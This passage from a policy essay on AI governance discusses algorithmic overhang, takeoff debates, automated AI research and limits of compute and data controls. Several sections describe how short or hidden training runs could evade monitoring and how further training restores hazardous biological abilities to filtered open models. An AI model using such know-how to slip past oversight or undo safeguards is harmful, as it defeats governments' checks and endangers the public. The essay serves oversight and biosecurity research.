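One such result would not be enough to alarm a government, because the savings might shrink in larger runs. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP and find that the advantage held or grew. They should also test whether the new system learns an unfamiliar practical task with fewer attempts and less total compute, because needing less of both on such tasks would shrink the safety margin most.

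## Whether today's inefficiency stores up a sudden jump

Suppose the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. If it falls threefold a year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, the drop takes about four years, and governments can lower their limits along the way. If a single discovery causes the entire drop, governments have no time to adjust, because companies can run the new method on all the chips they already bought for the old one.

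### Algorithmic and hardware overhang

An algorithmic overhang is a stock of undiscovered efficiency gains that would work on existing chips. Companies add to it unintentionally by buying chips for the methods they know. If those methods are wasteful, the companies end up with far more chips than a better method would need.

Hardware overhang is an older idea, mostly about running AI. *Hardware overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. If a human-level system needs 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 8 million copies almost immediately. If the software came while hardware was still scarce, only a few copies could run at first.

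People often confuse a surplus of idle hardware with an algorithmic overhang. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, covers both new algorithms that use existing computers far better and AI systems that copy themselves onto many machines. But even if every chip in the world were busy, there could still be a large algorithmic overhang if the chips were used inefficiently. The algorithmic overhang is the more serious possibility for compute governance, because better algorithms would shrink the training run itself.

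### A month's training in seven hours

At the rate achieved in Llama's training, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate for a brain-like learner, would therefore take them

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 29 days |
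| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 1.475 million (Colossus 2) | 2 days | 28 minutes |

Monitoring designed for month-long runs on giant clusters would give little warning of a seven-hour run on a giant cluster or a month-long run on a small one. Satellites can find the giant cluster, but they can't show that it spent one night on something new. The chips OpenAI was using in December 2025 could do the whole run in 24 minutes, so it would look like any other experiment. Under Shavit's scheme, only 3% of the 100,000 chips would save a snapshot in seven hours, but those nearly 3,000 chips would give inspectors some chance of discovering the run later, when the model is already a finished file.

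Seven hours is a minimum, though, and a brain-like learner might need much longer. Language models can process millions of tokens in parallel, but a learner that had to go through its experiences in order would have to run at about 38,000 times human speed to fit 30 years into seven hours. If it updated itself 200 times per simulated second, roughly the fastest that neurons fire, each update would have to finish in 0.13 microseconds. Light travels only about 40 metres in that time, so 100,000 chips spread over several buildings couldn't all exchange results between updates. The developer would have to train many copies at once and merge what they had learned, and nobody knows whether that would work for such a learner.

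The month-long run on 1,000 chips is much less demanding because it needs only 380 times human speed, so the small hidden run may be the more realistic danger.

### Why some people expect a jump

Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that AI progress will involve a sudden change. In his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he points out that human brains are only about four times as large as those of our ape-like ancestors, and that evolution enlarged them in a few million years without running into steeply diminishing returns. That modest change in the brain led to farming, science and spaceflight.

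Byrnes expects the jump to come from an algorithm he thinks language models lack. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he guesses that once a brain-like learner does anything impressive, zero to 30 person-years of further research would make it superhuman. A learner missing an essential part might do so little that nobody outside the field pays attention. The finished version could teach itself most of what language models needed years of engineering to acquire.

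Chess is a precedent for hardware being good enough long before the software. In 1997 it took an IBM supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on LessWrong, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 100-megahertz home computer chip from 1994. The post estimates that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for chess by two orders of magnitude, and guesses that future AI algorithms could use today's hardware two to three orders of magnitude more efficiently. With a gain of two orders, a training run that needs 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^24.

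### Why others expect gradual change

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the best-known argument for continuity in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies will compete to improve it, so one team is unlikely to find a huge gain that all the others have missed. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, though growth would be far faster than any in history.

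He also answers the argument from human brains. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival in a forest, and being slightly better at physics would hardly have helped them. AI developers have been trying to make their systems generally useful all along, so they should notice partial successes that evolution did not select for.

Katja Grace's 2020 summary for AI Impacts, *Discontinuous progress in history*, covers 37 technological trends and finds ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in one jump. With nuclear weapons, explosive power per kilogram jumped by thousands of years of progress. Ten in 37 is not the odds of a jump in a randomly chosen technology, because AI Impacts mostly examined cases in which a jump seemed likely.

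Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, forecasts AI progress without assuming a sudden discovery. Davidson assumes that capability depends on physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that AI gradually takes over more of the research that raises both. His median estimate is that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and he gives roughly a 10% chance that it would take less than three months.

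Davidson's model can't refute Byrnes, because efficiency in the model rises smoothly with research effort, and the discovery of a single missing algorithm can't multiply it by 100. But the model does show that governments could be short of time even without such a discovery.

### One big idea or many small ones

Recent history gives some support to people who expect big ideas. Two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for most of the progress Gundlach and colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023.

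However, the transformer's compute savings grow with scale, and the largest weren't available in 2017 because nobody was training large enough models. Companies got those savings over several years as they built bigger clusters. For one idea to cause a sudden fall in the compute requirement, it would have to save a lot of compute in small runs too. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to do that, but the transformer is not an example of it.

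Some apparent jumps combine several improvements. Josephson compares DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, with Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million on somewhat better chips. The two models came out five months apart. DeepSeek achieved this elevenfold reduction through several changes, including a more compact way of storing text the model has processed, lower-precision arithmetic, and a mixture-of-experts design. Researchers had been working on mixture-of-experts models for years, so the gain was less sudden than it looks from outside.

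Large gains can also build up steadily. *Computing Overhang* cites a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. The advisers credited about 1,000-fold of this to faster processors and 43,000-fold to better algorithms. Over 15 years, a 43,000-fold gain is an average of just over twofold a year. Volunteers similarly built Stockfish through many years of small improvements.

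### Whether new methods work well at once

A new method might be slow and unreliable at first, which would give governments time to notice it. One of the ten jumps that AI Impacts found was in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1987 a university team discovered one that worked at 93 kelvin, up from a record of 23 only a year or so earlier. The team didn't need a giant laboratory, but the material was a brittle ceramic, and engineers took many years to make useful wire from it.

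Some AI methods have worked well from the start. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards, got 15% of images wrong in a recognition contest, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The transformer beat the best existing translation systems in the paper that introduced it. But each was at first a large advance at one task, and general-purpose systems took years of further work.

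Early inefficiency would also have to be severe to protect anyone. If the first version of the new method wasted 99% of its compute, the run in the example would take 10^26 FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could still finish in 29 days. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years, so early inefficiency could hold small actors back a lot, but only until somebody published a more efficient version.

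### Whether finding them takes large experiments

Governments would at least know where to look if only a company with an enormous cluster could discover the new method. Most of the compute that goes into a model is used before its final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute went to final runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that never contributed directly to a product. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, found similar proportions at Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing their shares.

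By that ratio, the research behind a 10^24 FLOP run would take about 10^25 FLOP altogether. This doesn't make the research very visible, because developers can divide it into thousands of small jobs over several years, and many useful innovations have needed no more than one server to test. But the first team to find a method needs much more compute than the second, because a competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip most of the experiments.

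A small group could also invent a powerful method without realising it, because it couldn't afford to test the method at scale. If the results at 10^21 FLOP were good but not astonishing, a large company would probably be the first to discover how powerful the method was, and the jump would happen where governments can already see it. Byrnes's scenario requires small-scale results so good that nobody needs a giant cluster to recognise the method's importance.

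### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Some people oppose limits on large training runs because they think a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and factories would keep making chips, so when the pause ended or somebody broke it, the delayed progress would arrive all at once.

The size of the jump depends on what else the pause stops. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year at the low rate. If both continued during a four-year pause, the largest possible run would become about 9,600 times as effective. The last row of the table uses the milder case of Scher's informal guess about a research ban, in which progress slows to a tenth of its usual pace.

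| What stops for four years | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs only | 119× | 81× | 9,600× |
| Large runs and chip sales | None | 81× | 81× |
| Large runs, chip sales and most research | None | 1.6× | 1.6× |

Without any pause, developers would have made the same 9,600-fold gain gradually. The first kind of pause delays the use of the gains and then lets developers use them all at once, which could be worse than gradual progress if nobody used the four years to prepare.

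The usual reply is that even a pause on large runs alone would slow research and chip purchases. Developers learn a lot from training large models, and they wouldn't pay to test ideas they couldn't use. They also buy chips with money they earn, or hope to earn, from better models. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Investors would be unlikely to keep spending at this pace if companies stopped releasing new models, though companies would still need many chips to run the existing ones.

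A reader commenting on AI Impacts' blog argues that AI could build up an overhang, unlike most technologies. The reader expects most technologies not to build one up because they are limited by research on the technology itself. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI paused, since other industries also pay for better chips.

Governments could reduce the shock by lifting the limit in steps, perhaps tenfold a year, as long as they still controlled the large clusters. That wouldn't help against hidden clusters, which could use better algorithms during the pause as well as after it. Even with no new chips, the 81-fold gain in efficiency in the table's second row would use up most of a 100-fold safety margin.

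An older version of the argument concludes that developers should go as fast as they can, so that the smartest AI systems always need most of the world's computing power. Then no breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them, and society would have time to adapt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They call racing ahead suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe.

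If today's methods are very inefficient, the argument for racing also fails because racing doesn't prevent a sudden jump. It keeps all the chips busy so that no hardware sits idle, but developers can switch the busy chips to a more efficient algorithm too. Racing also pays for more chips that can run the new algorithm.

### When AI does the research

AI systems might cause a sudden jump without a brilliant human idea, by doing AI research themselves, improving their own algorithms, and using the improvements to do research faster. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) consider AI that could fully automate AI research. They point out that software improvements alone could make AI much more capable on existing hardware, so the process wouldn't have to wait for better chips, which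 sceptics often note take years to design and manufacture.

Better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson think a runaway process is a serious possibility given past rates of software progress, although it might stall because there is too little compute for experiments or because each new model takes time to train.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as an elasticity, the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. It includes the extra research that better AI makes possible. If the elasticity is above 1, progress keeps accelerating with no additional people or chips. At an elasticity of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If efficiency now rises tenfold a year, a doubling takes 3.6 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about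 28 months. At 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows.

Yudkowsky has compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When each splitting atom split slightly fewer than one other atom on average, the reaction died away. When the number reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. The scientists had calculated in advance where this tiny difference would have such a large effect.

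AI research has no comparable calculation, but Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough one. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain in productivity per point has been about 9% since coding agents became available, and that it is rising.

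Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, and no further improvement to it could cut the total below 50%. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Llama's training used chips at 41% of their rated speed, so better use of the same chips could have made it at most 2.4 times faster.

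If no such limit applied, the gains could be enormous. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software alone could bring gains equal to four jumps the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, each worth roughly a thousandfold increase in compute. One such jump would reduce a 10^26 FLOP training run to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in six months.

### Conflicting reports from Anthropic and Google

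METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 trying to measure this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at a leading developer so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

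METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

The public evidence gives these conclusions only limited support. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The case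 for a lasting acceleration depends on internal models that outsiders can't test.

METR also examined a risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

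Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a larger speed-up in algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and training compute grows fivefold, as Epoch AI finds, algorithms would have to improve 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three. She then assumes that researchers' work and the compute for their experiments matter equally, in which case the work has to speed up by the square of that range, or four- to ninefold. Because the easy discoveries are made first, she settles on about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

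If the figure of 2.7 times the old pace is taken literally, efficiency rises about 500-fold a year. That would use up the earlier safety margin against 16 hidden H100s in one year instead of 2.7. But the hidden developer would need Anthropic's latest algorithms, and progress on benchmarks with clear answers may overstate progress on other tasks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once extra compute for experiments is counted. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more of this compute. In Tadepalli's model, ten times as much research labour multiplies progress by 3.5, while ten times as much of both labour and experimental compute multiplies it by ten. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends on a resource that governments can see, and limiting R&D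 compute would slow it down.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. The first finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that humans remain involved even though AI is automating some of the work.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because if improvements keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend. An interview about a product line is also weaker evidence than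 a safety report.

For now, METR's findings fit Davidson's picture better than Byrnes's. METR found the existing process running faster at a company with more than a million H100-equivalents, and reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If Davidson is right, governments would have less time than they thought, but they would know which companies to watch.

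### Evidence that would favour each side

One sign of a coming jump would be a method that beat ordinary training by a large factor in small runs and kept its advantage as the runs grew. A model that matched the frontier using less than 10^23 FLOP, without distillation from a stronger model, would be very strong evidence, but it would come too late to prepare. An earlier sign would be a brain-like learner, running on a single chip, that picked up unfamiliar practical skills from a few hours' experience, even if it knew very little.

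The strongest evidence for continuity would be a brain-like learner that improved slowly in public, with several years of mediocre products before a good one. Another sign would be if Anthropic's acceleration faded when its R&D compute stopped growing, since that would mean AI researchers can't get far without new chips. If the pace held up on a fixed amount of compute, a software-only explosion would look much more likely. Anthropic could test this by holding one research team's compute constant, without slowing the rest of the company.

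The smooth progress of the past decade is weaker evidence against a sudden jump than it seems. An algorithmic overhang doesn't show up in any trend until somebody finds the algorithm, so people who expect a jump and people who don't would both predict steady improvement in one kind of model beforehand.

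## Why training data is harder to control than compute

If a new method let someone train a dangerous model on a handful of chips, governments would need another way to stop them. The model would still need training data, so some researchers propose controlling data as well as compute.

Data is far easier to hide than chips. Llama 3.1-405B's training text takes up about 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives, and a 10-gigabit connection could copy it in about 14 hours. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could train a smaller, 41-billion-parameter model in a year on about 800 billion tokens, roughly Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Those tokens take up three terabytes, and anyone can download larger collections for free.

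### Data and chips as control points

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue for controlling data, but they begin with the properties that make it difficult. Data lacks almost everything that makes chips governable:

| | AI chips | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | A chip does one job at a time | Any number of developers can use the same file at once |
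| Copying | Takes an advanced factory | Costs almost nothing |
| Moving | Someone has to ship them | Travels over the internet or in a pocket |
| Taking back | The holder can cut off access, and a government can seize the hardware | Copies remain after a seizure |
| Making more | A few companies can do it | Anyone can write text or have a model write it |
| What an inspector learns | How much training could have happened | What a model could have learned |

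Data is also easy to tamper with. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that someone with few resources can plant harmful material on websites that developers commonly scrape for training data.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed making training data a bottleneck through a public trust that would control access to web text and to data from paid online workers. It predicted that developers of the most capable models would struggle without that access. A trust could still control some new material, but it can't recall collections that people have already downloaded.

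### The case for controlling it anyway

A compute limit applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on data about pathogens, and regulators can use tests to distinguish the two only once the models exist. Hausenloy and colleagues want governments to act earlier by keeping harmful material out of training data. They see several points at which governments could intervene, from the people who produce data to the companies that sell it.

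They recommend five measures. Producers of dangerous documents would hide unique strings called "canary tokens" in them, and developers would have to search for these strings and exclude any document that contained one. Developers would also have to filter out harmful content, guard their datasets against theft, and disclose their training data to a government auditor. Companies that sell data would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

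Most of these measures work only if the developer cooperates. A secret project would ignore the canary tokens and report nothing to the auditor. Customer checks and better security could keep data away from such a project, but only if no free copy exists.

Hausenloy and colleagues also expect scarcity to give governments some leverage, citing estimates that developers will run out of public text between 2026 and 2032. They write that data requirements rise roughly in line with compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla results imply that they rise more slowly, closer to the square root of compute, so a training run with a hundred times the compute needs only about ten times as much text. Either way, a shortage of text would hardly affect a project with 16 chips.

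Models can also write new training data. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens, which one H100 could perform in about four days at the rate achieved in Llama's training. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model without a dangerous skill can't write text that teaches it. The danger comes from models that the rules don't cover, and from versions that a developer hasn't yet trained to refuse harmful requests. They concede that synthetic data could let someone assemble a dangerous dataset in secret, and that this would be easier if models needed less data to learn. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* warns that synthetic data could weaken compute governance too.

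However, laboratory measurements are harder to replace with model-generated data than ordinary text is, because a model cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Researchers have tested data controls most in biology.

### Removing hazardous text before training

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether a model stays ignorant of a subject that its training text leaves out. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a four-hundredth of the European Union's threshold, and three H100s could do it in about seven months.

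O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of technical terms from papers on biology that could be misused. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8% to 9% of all documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and they found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

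The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two chips. This was far less effective than similar attacks on models with safeguards added after training, where other researchers had typically undone the safeguards within a few hundred steps.

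Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A safeguard applied after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

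O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could combine dozens of papers that its user wouldn't understand. Because models can use passages they weren't trained on, companies that keep their models on their own servers can store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

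In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that filtering makes a model slow to relearn. They found that a low-compute adjustment that leaves a model's answers unchanged let a filtered model learn its practice questions about as fast as an unfiltered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to relearning. The filtered model still scored lower on questions it hadn't practised, 54% against 60%, but that gap is uncertain because the test was short and had only three runs.

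Both studies use multiple-choice questions that test factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, and they removed many questions whose answers models could guess. Even the improved test doesn't measure whether a model could help someone do laboratory work.

### What filtering is worth in compute

Filtering individual words can work better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data, and compared each model's predictions of medical text with those of models trained on all the data.

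Removing medical tokens from the training data left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents left it equivalent to a model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, or 11 days on one H100. With medical tokens removed, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model does after the first two or three minutes of training. The penalty also grew with model size.

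The 7,000-fold penalty applies only to developers who lack the text that was filtered out. It would be very valuable if it applied to everyone, because it is larger than the 500-fold safety margin against 16 hidden H100s. But a developer who has the text can include it and avoid the penalty, so filtering protects much better against misuse of a particular company's model than against a secret training run.

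### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next token. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters, using roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the European threshold, but 22 times the threshold for biological models in the revoked American order.

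According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. The exclusion worked in that Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, similarly weakened its performance on viral tasks by leaving out viral proteins.

However, Arc published Evo 2's parameters, and the genomes it had excluded from training were already public. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on genetic sequences from human viruses and partly restored the missing abilities. The model also improved on viruses that weren't in the new training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal calculations contained useful information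 about viruses even without further training, and describes current data exclusion as a limited safeguard.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that excluding certain genomes from an open model's training data slows or deters people who want to misuse the model but doesn't block them. Restoring the missing abilities has historically taken time and skill, and coding agents can now supply some of the skill. The exclusion would have been much more effective if the genomes had been hard to get.

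### Restricting data before anyone publishes it

In Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the proposal is to control the most dangerous biological data at its source. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
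| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed and logged |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread and cross between species | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses contagious, harmful or resistant to treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

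For the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing centre, which would run it on the data and release only checked results. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, its parameters would have to stay in the centre. The centre would therefore need enough AI chips for training, and its operators would control both the data and the compute.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board of experts to write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would be entitled to quick decisions and could appeal them.

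The rules would cover only newly created data because nobody can recall high-risk data after it reaches the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. A related paper in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), likewise proposes limits on only a narrow set of pathogen data, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* puts the restricted share at about 1%.

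The value of restricting data depends on which data a dangerous model needs. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that genetic sequences alone reveal little about how a virus behaves, so a model also needs laboratory measurements, which are scarce and expensive to produce. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If larger models could do this for the most dangerous traits, their framework would need revising, and restrictions on new measurements would protect much less, because so many sequences are already public.

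Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which should help once officials have recognised the outbreak. But in the first days, when scientists are still working out what they are dealing with, even a quick approval process might cause a harmful delay.

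*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends giving verified scientists more access than the public, but finds that nobody has systematically deployed checks on who should have access for AI and biosecurity. Specialised biology models need these checks more than chatbots do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a model of genomes or proteins can't assess its user's intentions or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

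A national system also wouldn't cover other countries' data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that if a developer has access to secret or state-controlled datasets, outsiders can't easily judge what its model could do. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework works in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

### What a list of sources reveals

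Governments could also ask developers what data they trained their models on. The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites this rule and China's requirement that training data come from lawful sources as evidence that the law has begun to govern data.

Neither rule is aimed mainly at dangerous capabilities. The Act's explanatory text describes a broad summary of the main datasets, intended partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Such a summary could reveal that a company had used a particular genetic database, which might prompt a regulator to ask questions, but it wouldn't show how well the model had learned from that data.

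In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered and unfiltered models drew on the same collections of text and differed in less than a tenth of their documents, so a summary that listed only the sources could look identical for both. A reader would need a description of the filter to tell which model was better at answering questions about hazardous biology.

The fuller disclosure that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would help more, because an auditor with the actual text could search it for hazardous material. The auditor would still need to know that the company had handed over everything. Shavit's scheme could help with this, since it ties a record of the training data to snapshots taken from the chips. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that compute shows "that training occurred, though not on what data", so governments need to check both compute and data.

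### Data that companies buy

Free web text no longer meets all of developers' needs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a growing market in licensed and private data, in which some AI companies pay high prices for new, high-quality material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a report that Mercor, a start-up that connects AI companies with experts, was discussing an investment that would value it at $10 billion.

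Developers also train models in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. An environment might contain a broken program to repair, or a copy of an office system in which the model must do an accountant's work. Building one often requires people who know the job well.

When a developer buys this kind of data, it is easier to trace than web text, because the sale produces contracts and payments and the experts know what they were asked to teach. Hausenloy and colleagues' customer checks would fit this market well. Suppliers could, for example, have to report large orders for virologists' advice or for practice in breaking into computer networks. Regulators would then learn, before training began, what a company wanted its model to be good at.

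After delivery, though, an environment is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Large developers can also build environments themselves, increasingly with help from their own models, and a developer trying to catch up can avoid buying environments by distilling a finished model.

With present methods, training on an environment also takes a lot of compute. In the earlier example, 16 H100s would take about four years to make a thousand attempts at each of 10,000 practice tasks. Someone who stole the tasks would still need the chips, at least until models can learn each task in a few attempts.

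### Narrow models that need few chips

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that it is outdated to think the largest, most compute-intensive models drive AI risk. That goes too far for general-purpose models, since new capabilities still tend to appear first in some of the largest. The argument is more convincing for models built for a single task. *The Conscience Fallacy* similarly argues that a fairly small model can match a larger one if its training data is specific enough.

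The protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. If a dangerous biological model needed the same amount of compute, 16 hidden H100s could train 2,000 of them in a year, and the safety margin would be 0.0005. No realistic compute threshold or inspection scheme would catch such a run.

If the model depended on unpublished measurements of dangerous viruses, those measurements would be much harder to get than the chips. Producing them takes trained staff, live samples and secure laboratories, all of which are easier for a government to find than a few computers. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and coding skill are now widely available, while biological data remains expensive and takes expertise to produce.

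The same approach wouldn't work for a model that was dangerous because it was good at hacking or AI research. The relevant code, manuals and papers are public, and millions of people need them for ordinary work. Data controls therefore can't replace compute controls for general-purpose models, but they could cover some specialised models that compute controls miss. The data would have to be very secure, because a model that could learn from few examples might get everything it needed from one small leak.

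## Whether seeing a training run allows anyone to stop it

Limits on data and compute both need someone who can enforce them. A government could know where every large cluster is and still be unable to stop a training run on one of them, because it may not know what the cluster is doing or may have no way to make the owner stop.

North Korea's nuclear programme is the clearest case of governments knowing what a programme was for and still failing to stop it. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement on AI borrows heavily from arms control, point out that North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept working on nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

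A government can also have some control over training runs without knowing much about them. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy. That probably prevents some runs, though American officials could not say which ones.

### What satellites show at Horinger

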